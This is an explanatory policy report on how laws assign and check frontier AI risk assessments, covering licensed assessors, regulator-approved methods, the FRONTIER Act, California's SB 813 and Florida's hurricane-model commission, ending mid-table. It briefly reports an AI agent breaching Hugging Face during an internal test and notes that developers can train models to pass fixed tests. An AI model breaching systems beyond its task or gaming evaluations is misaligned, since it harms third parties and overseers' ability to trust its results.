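# Licensed assessors and regulator-approved methods in mandatory frontier AI risk assessments

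## What a frontier AI risk assessment is and what a law can fix about it

A frontier AI risk assessment is a documented judgement of what serious harms one of the most capable AI models could cause, how likely and how large those harms are, and whether the model's safeguards are adequate. A developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google can use one to decide whether to release a model, release it with restrictions or withhold it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws requiring developers to assess these risks. Through much of 2026, members of the US Congress have proposed that someone other than the developer do the assessments, or at least check them.

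Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made an early proposal for frontier AI risk assessments in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They argued that these models are hard to regulate because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot easily stop people with access to a model from misusing it, and models spread. They wanted developers to assess risk before deployment, use the results to decide whether and how to deploy, and repeat the assessment when significant new information about a model's capabilities emerges.

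Governments have taken up much of this. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes up to June 2026 and found four obligations in all of them: a written safety framework, its publication, a risk assessment, and measures to reduce the risk. The nine differed on whether an outsider must test the model.

### One assessment, step by step

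Take an invented case, with invented numbers. A developer has trained a new model and must decide whether to sell access to it.

A risk assessment starts with a specific hazard, because "cyber risk" is too vague to estimate. For example, the developer might assess the risk that a criminal group of modest skill uses the model to break into the control systems of an electricity grid and does more than $1 billion of damage. The $1 billion figure comes from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that is not law. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

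The developer must also decide where to look for the hazard. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal test and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). An assessment limited to released models would not have covered that model.

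The next step is to run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Here the developer builds replica networks and has the model attack them through a harness, which is the software, tools and settings used to run the test. If the model breaks in on 60 of 100 attempts, it might manage 80 with better tools or more time, so the result depends on both the model and the harness.

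Someone then has to work out how harm would come about. Suppose 20 criminal groups a year would try to attack a grid, each with a 0.1% chance of success without the model and a 0.5% chance with it. The difference between those chances is the uplift, the improvement over what other resources would give them. The bill makes a comparable adjustment by excluding risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form.

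Safeguards come off after that. The model may refuse suspicious requests, and the developer may watch accounts and close them. If these measures stop the model from helping in 90% of attempts, the estimate is

*added incidents per year = N × (p₁ − p₀) × (1 − s)*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *p₁* and *p₀* are the chances of success with and without the model, and *s* is the share of attempts in which the safeguards work. That gives 20 × 0.004 × 0.1 = 0.008, or one added incident in about 125 years.

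Finally, the developer compares the estimate with a threshold. If the threshold is one incident in 100 years, the model passes. If it is one in 1,000 years, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or hold the model back.

The score of 60 out of 100 is not part of that formula. It is only weak evidence for *p₁*, because a real grid has staff who notice intruders and equipment that no replica copies exactly. With the same score, the estimate falls to one incident in 1,250 years if only two groups a year would try, and rises to one in 25 years if 20 try and the safeguards work half the time, a fiftyfold difference. A model could also score 90 instead of 60 without changing the risk, if something the test never measured stops most attackers.

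Developers can avoid calculating risk by setting a threshold on capability instead, which is quicker and requires less guesswork about criminals. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require each large developer to publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model "has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk". But whoever picks the threshold must still judge how capability leads to harm, and outsiders will find that judgement harder to examine.

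### Who does the work, how, and what result is acceptable

A law can specify who carries out the risk assessment. It may allow anyone to do it, including the developer. It may require a registered auditor, who has met stated conditions and appears on a public list (the idea behind California's auditor registry), or a licensed assessor, who needs a regulator's permission to work and can lose it. It may also assign the assessment to the state itself.

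A law can also fix how the assessment is done. It may leave the choice of method open, set minimum requirements, require a method that a regulator has approved, or prescribe one method for everyone. And it can fix what result is acceptable.

Insurance illustrates the difference between a licensed preparer and an approved method. An insurer must set money aside for claims it has yet to pay. The law might let only an actuary with the supervisor's permission estimate the amount and sign an opinion that it is enough. She is a licensed preparer, because she produces the estimate and can lose her livelihood over it. The law might also require her to use a mortality table that the supervisor has accepted, which is an approved method. A legislature can have either without the other. It could let a licensed actuary use any technique she can defend, or let an unlicensed clerk fill in the supervisor's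 formula. Neither arrangement settles whether the money should last in 19 years out of 20 or in 199 out of 200, and no actuary can settle that by calculation.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill sets no numerical threshold for an acceptable result. Mitigation is acceptable when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. An assessor therefore couldn't reach a decision from the figure of 0.008 alone and would also need to assess the benefits. A model expected to lead to new medicines might pass with a level of risk that would make a chatbot only slightly better than existing ones fail.

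In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) made a similar distinction between who governs and how when they analyzed five American proposals. They pointed out that the two choices constrain each other, because whoever governs must be able to use the chosen tools. They also found no consensus among the proposals on which techniques best reduce AI risks, which is a bad sign for any regulator that has to choose some.

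The table places the main regimes by who does the work and how.

| Regime | Status | Who does the work | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Enacted | Developer; outside assessor optional | Free choice, under the developer's own framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | Developer; outside assessor optional | Free choice, under the developer's own framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted (approved by June 2026) | Developer, with a compulsory outside assessor | Free choice, under the developer's own framework |
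| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Enacted; the code is voluntary | Developer; the code adds an outside evaluator, with exceptions | Minimum requirements |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer, with a licensed assessor for the largest firms | Approved method, proposed by each assessor |
| American AI Security Act | Bill | The state (National Security Agency) | The state's own review |
| National AI Charter Act | Proposal | The state, in its own testing facilities | The state's own tests |

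The state and European rows are based on CSIS. Enacted law leaves the method largely to developers, and every design in which a regulator approves methods or runs the tests is still a bill or a proposal. One of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors outlined a revised version on 19 November 2026 but had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

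The White House has kept to voluntary arrangements. In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a nonbinding accord under which internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

### Preparing, verifying and auditing

In the grid example, the preparer is whoever arrives at 0.008 and signs for it. A verifier reviews the preparer's document, asking why it uses 20 groups, what supports the 90%, and whether the model would do better with a stronger harness. An auditor, in the strict sense, checks conduct against a stated standard. Here, the auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests it had promised on the model it later released, and whether it recorded what happened.

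Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still prepare the risk assessment. The sponsors' summary, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), describes developers publishing an assessment with each new or substantially modified model. A licensed "independent verification organization" would judge how well the developer manages the risk. Requiring a licensed preparer from outside the company, in the position of an actuary, would be a stronger measure, but none of the regimes in the table does this.

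The same bill separates two kinds of check that people often confuse. One is a compliance audit for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Each year, an outside auditor would report whether the developer had substantially complied with its own frontier AI framework, the written protocol for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The auditor would have to demonstrate competence but would not need a licence.

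Its adequacy assessment applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. In this assessment, a licensed body would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the developer promised. The body's lead partner would sign a certificate that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, and that the body was qualified and free of conflicts of interest.

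A developer can comply with its own framework and still have inadequate safeguards. For example, its framework might promise only one weak test a year, which it then runs. A developer that promises ten tests and runs nine has not complied, though its safeguards may be excellent. A compliance audit on its own therefore gives developers an incentive to promise less.

In everyday usage, "audit" can also mean an adequacy assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill's "independent audits", though not the whole bill, and describes an organization deciding whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough.

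### Licensing the assessor or licensing the developer

A licence for assessors controls who may judge a model, while a licence for developers controls who may build or sell one. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues listed developer licensing as an option, covering the deployment of frontier models and potentially their development.

The fullest current example is a plan for federal AI charters, which Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's office announced on 1 October in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). Every AI company would need a charter to do business in the United States, much as national banks do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress and smaller ones from a new federal authority,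 with reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate safety in isolated government facilities and receive federal approval before release.

The conditions go well beyond catastrophic risk. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and its board would need a union representative. The plan is a framework without bill text and, as Broadband Breakfast notes, it does not define "AI company".

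The two kinds of licence differ most when a regulator withdraws them. If an assessor loses its licence, the developer has to find another assessor, but a developer that loses its charter has to stop operating. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* likens that penalty to a corporate death sentence. The harsher sanction is not obviously more effective, because a regulator may hesitate to impose it on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

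The FRONTIER Act would make large developers file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee, which amounts to registration. It would not require developers to have a licence.

### Three positions and four disputes

Some people want the state to license assessors and approve the methods each one proposes. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, favours this approach because competing assessors can improve their methods, whereas a statute would lock in a single method.

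Others want the state to set the methods or run the tests itself. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Rep. Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American AI Security Act in November 2026, believes outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

The remaining position leaves the methods to developers and the auditors they hire, as enacted law largely does.

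The choice among these depends on four disputed issues. The first is whether anyone can yet estimate AI risk reliably enough for a regulator's approval of a method to mean much. The second is whether developers would find it easier to game a fixed method, which they can train an AI model to pass, or a risk model they built themselves. The third is whether a licence makes assessors competent, or independent of the companies that pay them. The fourth is whether a regulator can approve a method before it goes out of date, since AI capabilities change within months.

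## Licensing independent assessors and approving their own methods

Under this approach, lawmakers decide how much catastrophic risk the public should bear, private bodies propose ways to measure it, and a regulator licenses the bodies whose proposals it finds good enough. Developers then choose among the licensed bodies.

One argument for licensing independent assessors and approving their own methods is that nobody has shown which way of estimating the risk of an AI-assisted attack works best. If a government requires a single method and chooses badly, it will misjudge every developer in the same direction. When several methods are in use, their results will sometimes disagree, and the regulator can investigate those cases. A private assessor can also replace a weak test within days, while Congress may need years to amend a statute. When the FRONTIER Act appeared in July 2026, Andrew Freedman,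 the chief executive of Fathom, added that the competing verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes.

### From regulatory markets to California's SB 813

The idea goes back to "Regulatory Markets" (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wanted government to set objectives and license private regulators, who would compete over how to meet those objectives. The private regulators could write requirements, monitor companies and penalise violations. Every company in a covered field would have to pick one, but it could compare them on cost and efficiency and switch.

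In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposed a voluntary version of this. A government commission would license private bodies, each of which would publish its own safety standards and audit its clients once a year. A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (private lawsuits for injury or loss) over other people's misuse of its models, unless it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. Ball wanted several bodies because competition would hold down cost and complexity, and because open-weight models, agents and robotics might each need different standards. He also wanted to limit the commission's rulemaking power so that it could not gradually take over the private bodies' work.

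Ball recognised that developers might choose the most lenient body. To discourage this, he proposed that the commission could revoke the licence of a body found to be negligent, and every developer it had certified would immediately lose protection. Careful companies would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax assessor, even a cheap one.

The first version of California's SB 813 was close to Ball's design. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analysed that version, in which the state Attorney General would designate private bodies after judging their plans, but could not modify the plans. Certification of a model would have provided a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The committee's staff objected that a company could notice safety problems in a certified driving system, put the cars on the road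 anyway, and owe nothing to the family of a pedestrian killed by one of them. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that a claimant could rebut.

Later drafts moved power back to the state. In the January 2026 version, which LegiList's *SB 813* summarises, a new state commission would have designated the bodies, and each body would have had to carry out the plan it had filed. By June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the commission was to write the standards itself. The commission would have set a minimum standard for legal compliance and an advanced standard for developers that went well beyond the minimum.

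The law that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 neither licenses independent assessors nor requires a regulator to approve their methods. The final text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Applicants must list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use, but the agency designates organizations for their expertise, and the law sets no level of acceptable risk that their methods must ensure. Developers don't have to hire a designated organization. In a later lawsuit, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

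Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the law was a first step towards requiring more audits, and that safety audits work best against defined expectations. SB 813 defines what the state expects of assessors without defining what should be expected of models.

The table compares these designs with the federal bill.

| Design | Must developers take part? | Who decides on the assessor's methods? | Who gains legal protection? |
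|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal (2025) | No | The private body, once a commission accepts it as capable | Certified developers, for misuse by others |
| SB 813, first version (2025) | No | The private body, under a plan the Attorney General accepts | Anyone sued over a certified model |
| SB 813, June 2026 version | No | A state commission, which writes the standards | Nobody |
| SB 813 as enacted | No | The assessor, after listing them in its application | Nobody |
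| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, the largest | The assessor, under a plan the regulator must find adequate | Licensed assessors |

Several advocates of the idea have a stake in it. Fathom sponsored SB 813, and Ball held a fellowship there when he wrote his paper. Fathom told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that probably only a handful of entities had the expertise to qualify, and named itself as one of them. An argument isn't wrong because its author might profit from it, but a market for assessments needs assessors, and Fathom, a prospective assessor, estimated that there were few.

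### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The federal bill, H.R. 9925, grew out of a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill. Critics attacked the draft for overriding state laws, and Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan narrowed it to frontier safety. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the licensing rules within 180 days of enactment and then issue and revoke licences.

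Duties grow with the size of the developer. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to publish a report with each new model and disclose serious safety incidents to the Under Secretary. Large developers would also have to undergo the compliance audit, and only the very largest would need a licensed assessor. King points out that a company must exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold to fall into that top tier, so one that spends well over $10 billion on research before it sells anything would be left out. The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation might no longer be covered.

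An applicant for a licence would file a plan. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the plan must set out:

- the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methodologies for judging a developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards;
- a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer has taken it;
- a way of keeping the methods up to date;
- any subcontractors, and the technical qualifications of everyone who will do the assessments.

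For the power-grid example, a serious plan would contain much more than a list of benchmark names. It would describe the replica networks and the harness, and explain how the assessor uses the break-in rate in tests to estimate the chance of success against a real utility. It would also explain where the assessor's figure for the number of criminal groups comes from, and what the assessor would tell a developer to do if the estimate were too high.

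Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that "every element" of its plan is adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks could advise. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for assessments, which any proposed method would have to meet. How strict those requirements would be depends on rules that nobody has written.

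Once hired, the assessor would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules if it tailored them narrowly to its trade secrets and confidential business information. The assessor would have to disclose any material limit on its access. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally.

The assessor would decide how often to report, but would have to do so at least every six months. If it files a report on 1 March, the regulator and the developer receive it at the same time, which stops the developer from withholding bad findings from the regulator. The bill does not, however, forbid an assessor from showing its client a draft. By 15 March the developer must describe in writing how it will respond to the recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on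 whether that response is adequate. By 31 March the developer must send a summary and the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the original report. If the assessor later concludes that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it has seven days to file a supplement.

The lead partner's signature covers accuracy and conflicts of interest, and also certifies that the assessment followed the Under Secretary's rules. An assessor that departed from the minimum requirements therefore could not leave a junior employee to take the blame.

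A developer that refused access or failed to respond would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill is much weaker when a developer responds promptly in writing but refuses to do what the assessor recommends. Its verification provisions do not plainly require the developer to make corrections. The Under Secretary's licensing rules must address "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but that phrase appears among the rules for assessors and may not apply to developers. Fathom, despite its enthusiasm, asked for a change that would let the government push companies to close identified gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

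Under the bill, an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, without prior notice if the danger left no time for it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days in ordinary cases and a final one 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. Penalties would be up to $10 million a day, with prison for wilful violations. For a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any methods the department had published for judging such risks. The bill therefore allows official methods alongside the private ones, though it does not require the Secretary to publish any.

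A model could fail the bill's test even if it fell well short of that emergency. Its developer might then receive a critical report every six months, publish the redacted version and change nothing. The statute would not require the developer to correct the problems, although publicity, customers and worried insurers may force it to.

### What counts as acceptable

The U.S. House of Representatives bill gives no formula for weighing a model's anticipated benefits against its catastrophic risk, but the plainest reading is a comparison of expected values:

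*sum of (q × b) > sum of (p × h)*

Here *q* is the chance of each benefit and *b* is its size, while *p* is the chance of each catastrophe and *h* is the harm it would do. An assessor might use words and ranges instead of single figures, but would still have to estimate these quantities, because knowing that a model can help design a pathogen is not enough to tell whether the danger outweighs the benefits.

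Whether a model passes can depend heavily on *p*, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a model brings $5 billion of benefits a year. In the grid example, it adds one incident in 125 years. If each incident costs $2 billion, the expected harm is $16 million a year, and the model passes easily. Now suppose it might also help someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million people. If the assessor values each life at $10 million, that pandemic costs $100 trillion, and the benefits outweigh it only if its yearly probability is below one in 20,000. The model passes if the assessor estimates that probability at one in 100,000, which makes the expected harm $1 billion a year, but fails at one in 10,000, which makes it $10 billion. The assessor would have to justify choosing one estimate over the other, and testing the model's knowledge of virology will not settle which is right.

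The test also ignores what a further safeguard would cost, because it compares only total benefits with total risk. Suppose a $10 million filter would cut the risk from the model with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a pandemic to one in a million, saving $900 million a year in expected harm. The model would pass without the filter, because its $5 billion in benefits already exceeds the $1 billion in expected harm. The more useful a model is, the more cheap precautions its developer may omit. A test that required every safeguard worth its cost would avoid this problem.

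The bill does not specify how to value a life, whether a developer's profits count as a benefit, or how many years of benefits and harms to count. One licensed body might count hoped-for cures for cancer at full value while another counts only benefits that customers already enjoy. They would then apply different standards, and developers could choose the more generous one. This would conflict with supporters' claim that the state fixes the outcome and assessors compete only over how to reach it, an arrangement that Fathom says produces one public standard. The Under Secretary could prevent this with rules on valuation. Without such rules, private firms would decide much of the question that lawmakers were supposed to answer.

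### Can the regulator judge a plan?

To grant a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of a plan is adequate to *ensure* an acceptable result. To justify that finding, the Under Secretary would need to estimate how often the applicant's method passes a model that should fail. Measuring that takes a set of models whose true catastrophic risk is already known, and nobody has one. If the Under Secretary did have a reliable way to tell good risk estimates from bad ones, perhaps the government should simply publish it.

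Opponents of SB 813's first version raised this difficulty in 2025. The California Chamber of Commerce told the state Senate Judiciary Committee that the Attorney General's office lacked the technical expertise that approval required, and that phrases such as "acceptable mitigation of risk" gave no objective criteria. A coalition of civil society groups complained that the bill gave the Attorney General too little direction for deciding whether a plan was adequate. SB 813 would have made a law-enforcement office the regulator, whereas the federal bill has a dedicated official, expert panels and minimum requirements, which partly answer the complaint about expertise. However, the federal bill's wording on adequacy is hardly more precise than the wording these groups criticized.

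King suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that develops tests for advanced AI, could help. He argues that with enough money it could supply shared and respected methods while other officials handled licensing and enforcement. The Under Secretary could then compare a plan with those methods. But this would also weaken the competition King admires, because applicants who wanted a licence quickly would copy whatever CAISI had published.

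The supporters' better reply is that people can often recognise bad work even when they could not do better themselves. An official who has no method for estimating pandemic risk can still reject a plan that names no biologist, tests models with a weak harness, or leaves out how a test score becomes a probability. The official can also set rival applicants the same task. If three of them assess one model and report yearly risks of one in 1,000, one in 2,000 and one in a million, at least one is badly wrong, and the official can make each explain the gap. This would not show which is right, and all three might share an error. Approval can therefore screen out incompetent applicants, which is valuable, but it cannot at present certify that an estimate is accurate, and the finding the bill requires is closer to that. An official could honestly find instead that the plan uses the best available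 methods and states their uncertainty.

Methods would still need to be compared after licensing, but the bill does not guarantee this. Each developer needs only one assessor, so two methods may never be applied to the same model. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate a finding. Whether anyone learns from having many methods will depend on how often officials use that power.

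The developers' duty to hire an assessor begins up to a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on work, but the bill sets no deadline for that first licence. If the Under Secretary read "ensure" literally, they might license nobody, and the duty would never start. To get the scheme running, they would have to read the word loosely and license applicants largely on their credentials. SB 813's first version had the opposite problem, because it appeared to require the Attorney General to designate at least one body even if none was good enough.

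### Would good assessors apply?

The bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence after any of several findings. Some concern misconduct, such as a misleading plan, a serious departure from the plan or a loss of independence. Another is that new technology has made the assessor's methods obsolete. The most contentious is that models the assessor verified have failed to achieve acceptable mitigation.

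An assessor can defend itself against that last finding only if it can show that it identified the relevant weakness in a report and recommended adequate corrections, and that the failure occurred because the developer didn't make them, not because of any fault in the assessor's own methods. An assessor that used the best techniques of the day and missed a danger that everyone else also missed has no defence. The bill treats developers more leniently. It excuses a false statement in a model report if the statement was reasonable and the developer made it in good faith.

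A strict rule of this kind may deter the applicants a regulator most wants. A large firm with a strong reputation in other fields would risk it on every model it assessed, while a new company with few other assets would risk little beyond its licence. The rule also encourages assessors to write defensively, naming every weakness they can think of and recommending a correction for each, so that they can later point to the paragraph that covers whatever went wrong. The requirement that the corrections be adequate limits this somewhat.

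As the last column of the table shows, a licensed assessor would be immune from suits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A claimant would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Ball proposed protection for developers, but the FRONTIER Act gives it to their assessors instead. Without it, a single lawsuit could ruin a small firm, and few would apply for a licence. But people harmed through an assessor's ordinary negligence could recover nothing from it. The bill's daily penalties apply to developers, so an assessor would have almost no sanction to fear except losing its licence.

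That sanction would work poorly if the regulator waited for disasters before imposing it. Suppose a careless assessor passes models that carry a 2% chance of catastrophe each year, and a careful one passes models that carry 0.2%. After five years with one client each, the careless assessor still has a 90% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one, so a clean record is very little evidence of care. King expects assessors to build up track records that developers can compare. They will do so for speed and price, but a track record on preventing rare catastrophes would take decades to build.

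The federal bill's wording helps because it does not require a disaster. The test is whether mitigation was acceptable, and an official could find it unacceptable after a near miss or a second assessment that contradicted the first. SB 813's first version, by contrast, let the Attorney General revoke a designation when a certified model caused significant harm. Under the federal test, a catastrophe would also not prove that the assessor had failed, since a risk of one in 10,000 sometimes comes true. This is fair to good assessors in principle, but the official would again have to judge what the risk had really been, and after a catastrophe few officials would defend a firm that had called the risk acceptable.

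Ball's plan also put pressure on assessors' clients, who lost their legal protection when their assessor lost its licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose assessor lost its licence would need a new one, and the bill sets no grace period. If Fathom's estimate of a handful of qualified bodies holds nationally, the remaining assessors might not have capacity for another client, and an Under Secretary who knew this would hesitate to revoke a licence. King predicts a larger supply, with engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff of safety institutes founding new firms. The bill's sponsors seem unsure whether there will be enough assessors, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many are licensed and whether they can meet demand.

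Revoking an assessor's licence seems workable against fraud, broken promises and lost independence, all of which an official can establish from documents. As a penalty for wrong estimates, it is harsh on honest assessors and takes a long time to catch careless ones. Congress could soften it by letting an assessor keep its licence if it followed its approved plan, disclosed its uncertainty and corrected the method once the error emerged.

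### Where the bill stands

The FRONTIER Act is not law. According to King, the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking the bill and may advance it without Obernolte, her Republican co-author, who has not yet agreed to the changes. The July text would stop states from placing new obligations on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's version would override only state laws less stringent than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. None of the reported changes would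 affect how assessors gain or lose a licence.

H.R. 9925 will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any version not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, and Lau and colleagues report that some incoming House committee leaders are already lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

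## Having the state set the methods or run the tests itself

Suppose Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and two licensed assessors filed their first reports. One estimates the yearly chance of a catastrophe from developer A's model at one in 1,000, and the other estimates it at one in 5,000 for developer B's model. Nobody could tell whether B's model is safer or B's assessor assumed fewer criminals. If both assessors had used the same method, the comparison would be useful even if the method were badly wrong. For example, if the method overstated every risk tenfold, B's model would still be correctly ranked as five times safer than A's. But the estimates would mislead a regulator checking whether either model met a fixed threshold, and the ranking could be wrong if the method overstated one developer's risk more than the other's.

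A common method also limits how far assessors can compete on leniency. An assessor that must use the state's figure for the number of attackers cannot win clients by hinting that it would use a smaller one, although it can still be generous wherever the method leaves room for judgement. After an accident, a judge or a journalist could look up the prescribed test and ask whether the developer ran it and what the result was. When each assessor has its own method, that inquiry becomes a dispute between expert witnesses about whether the method was any good.

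The state can also run the tests itself. A state tester has no client to please and can use classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do.

### How Florida approves hurricane models

For three decades, Florida's Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology has regulated a method of estimating catastrophic risk. Before the 1990s, insurers set the hurricane part of a home insurance premium largely from past claims. Few severe storms had struck Florida in the preceding decades, so this method produced low premiums. Hurricane Andrew bankrupted several insurers in 1992. The surviving insurers turned to computer models, which implied much higher premiums, but the models belonged to private firms that kept their workings secret. Regulators and insurers argued over whether to trust the models.

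The legislature created the commission in 1995 to settle those arguments. Under section 627.0628 of the Florida Statutes, its purpose is to have experts evaluate models, to resolve conflicts among actuaries and improve the methods used to set insurance rates. Its members include the state's insurance consumer advocate, actuaries from government and industry, and specialists in meteorology, statistics, computer systems and structural engineering.

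A hurricane model simulates many thousands of years of storms. For each storm it calculates the wind at every insured house, converts the wind into damage, and applies the terms of the policy. The result is

*average annual loss = sum of (yearly chance of each storm × loss from that storm)*

In a made-up example, a house faces only two kinds of storm. One has a 2% chance of happening each year and would do $60,000 of damage, and the other has a 10% chance and would do $5,000. The average annual loss is $1,200 + $500 = $1,700, and the insurer bases its premium on that figure.

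The commission publishes standards that any model must meet, but it does not tell modellers how to do this calculation. The standards appear in its *Report of Activities* under general, meteorological, statistical, vulnerability, actuarial and computer headings. Modellers must base storm frequency on the National Hurricane Center's historical record, and their models must reproduce insurers' losses from past hurricanes without bias. Expected losses may not rise when a building gets stronger and everything else stays the same.

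Another standard requires each component of a model to be sound on its own. A modeller cannot offset wind speeds that are too low with damage rates that are too high, even if the total is right. An AI regulator could adopt this rule directly. In the power-grid example, it would stop an assessor from combining an implausibly large number of criminal groups with implausibly effective safeguards to reach a reasonable-looking 0.008.

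To be approved, a model must meet every standard. The modeller files a submission explaining how its model does so, and experts in each field sign certifications. The commission then sends its Professional Team, made up of an actuary, a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer and a computer scientist. The team spends several days at the modeller's offices, where it can examine code and data that the firm would never publish. It reports to the commission on whether it could verify compliance with each standard, but it does not decide on approval. The commissioners question the modeller at public meetings, which they may close to discuss trade secrets, and then vote.

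Acceptance applies to a numbered version of the model. If a change to the model alters any residential loss figure for Florida, the modeller must give it a new version number and cannot assume that the old acceptance covers the new version. The statute requires the commission to revise its hurricane standards every odd-numbered year, so modellers return about every two years, which would be a long interval for AI.

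Under the statute, an insurer that applies to the Office of Insurance Regulation for approval of its home insurance rates must calculate hurricane losses with a method the commission has found accurate or reliable, and it may not adjust the output. It can keep using a model for 120 days after the acceptance expires. The office may still reject the rates for other reasons, such as excessive expenses or profit. Florida therefore has one body approve the method and another decide whether the resulting price is acceptable. The state does not license the people who build the models, although the standards require them to have suitable qualifications.

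This system is less uniform than the case for a common method suggests, because several models can be accepted at once and can estimate different losses for the same house. An insurer that wants higher rates has a reason to prefer the model that estimates higher losses. A public model, which Florida paid a university-led team to build, is a partial remedy because the regulator can use it to check a company's figures. An AI regulator might likewise keep its own reference method, even if it allowed others.

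Florida can run this system because it has data. More than 100 hurricanes have struck the state since records began in 1851, and insurers' claims files show how different kinds of houses fared in different winds. A modeller can leave out a storm, estimate its losses from the rest of the data, and compare the estimate with what insurers paid. Meteorologists can also, without waiting for a new disaster, check the wind part of a model against instrument readings.

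Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes comparable to the one for hurricanes, or claims files from criminals using frontier models to attack power grids. Unlike hurricanes, AI models also change from one version to the next, and their developers can train them to do well on a fixed test. A commission for AI could copy Florida's written standards, visiting experts and version numbers, and use them to reject risk estimates that were illogical, undocumented or inconsistent with test results. It could not yet check estimates against actual losses, so it would have little basis for calling a method "accurate or reliable", as Florida's commission must.

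### Five proposals for AI

The main American proposals for a larger state role would have the state choose tests or set standards. As their sponsors describe them, none prescribes a formula for estimating risk. An assessor would get more guidance on measuring a model's ability to break into a replica grid than on using that score to estimate the chance of a real attack.

| Proposal | Who would choose the method | Who would run it | What would follow from a bad result |
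|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | Department of Energy | Department of Energy | No set failing score; the results inform a plan for later rules |
| OpenAI's blueprint (June 2026) | CAISI, working with developers | CAISI | Recommendations and publicity, but no power to block release |
| Hassabis's standards body (2026) | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | At first nothing binding; later, no release in the United States |
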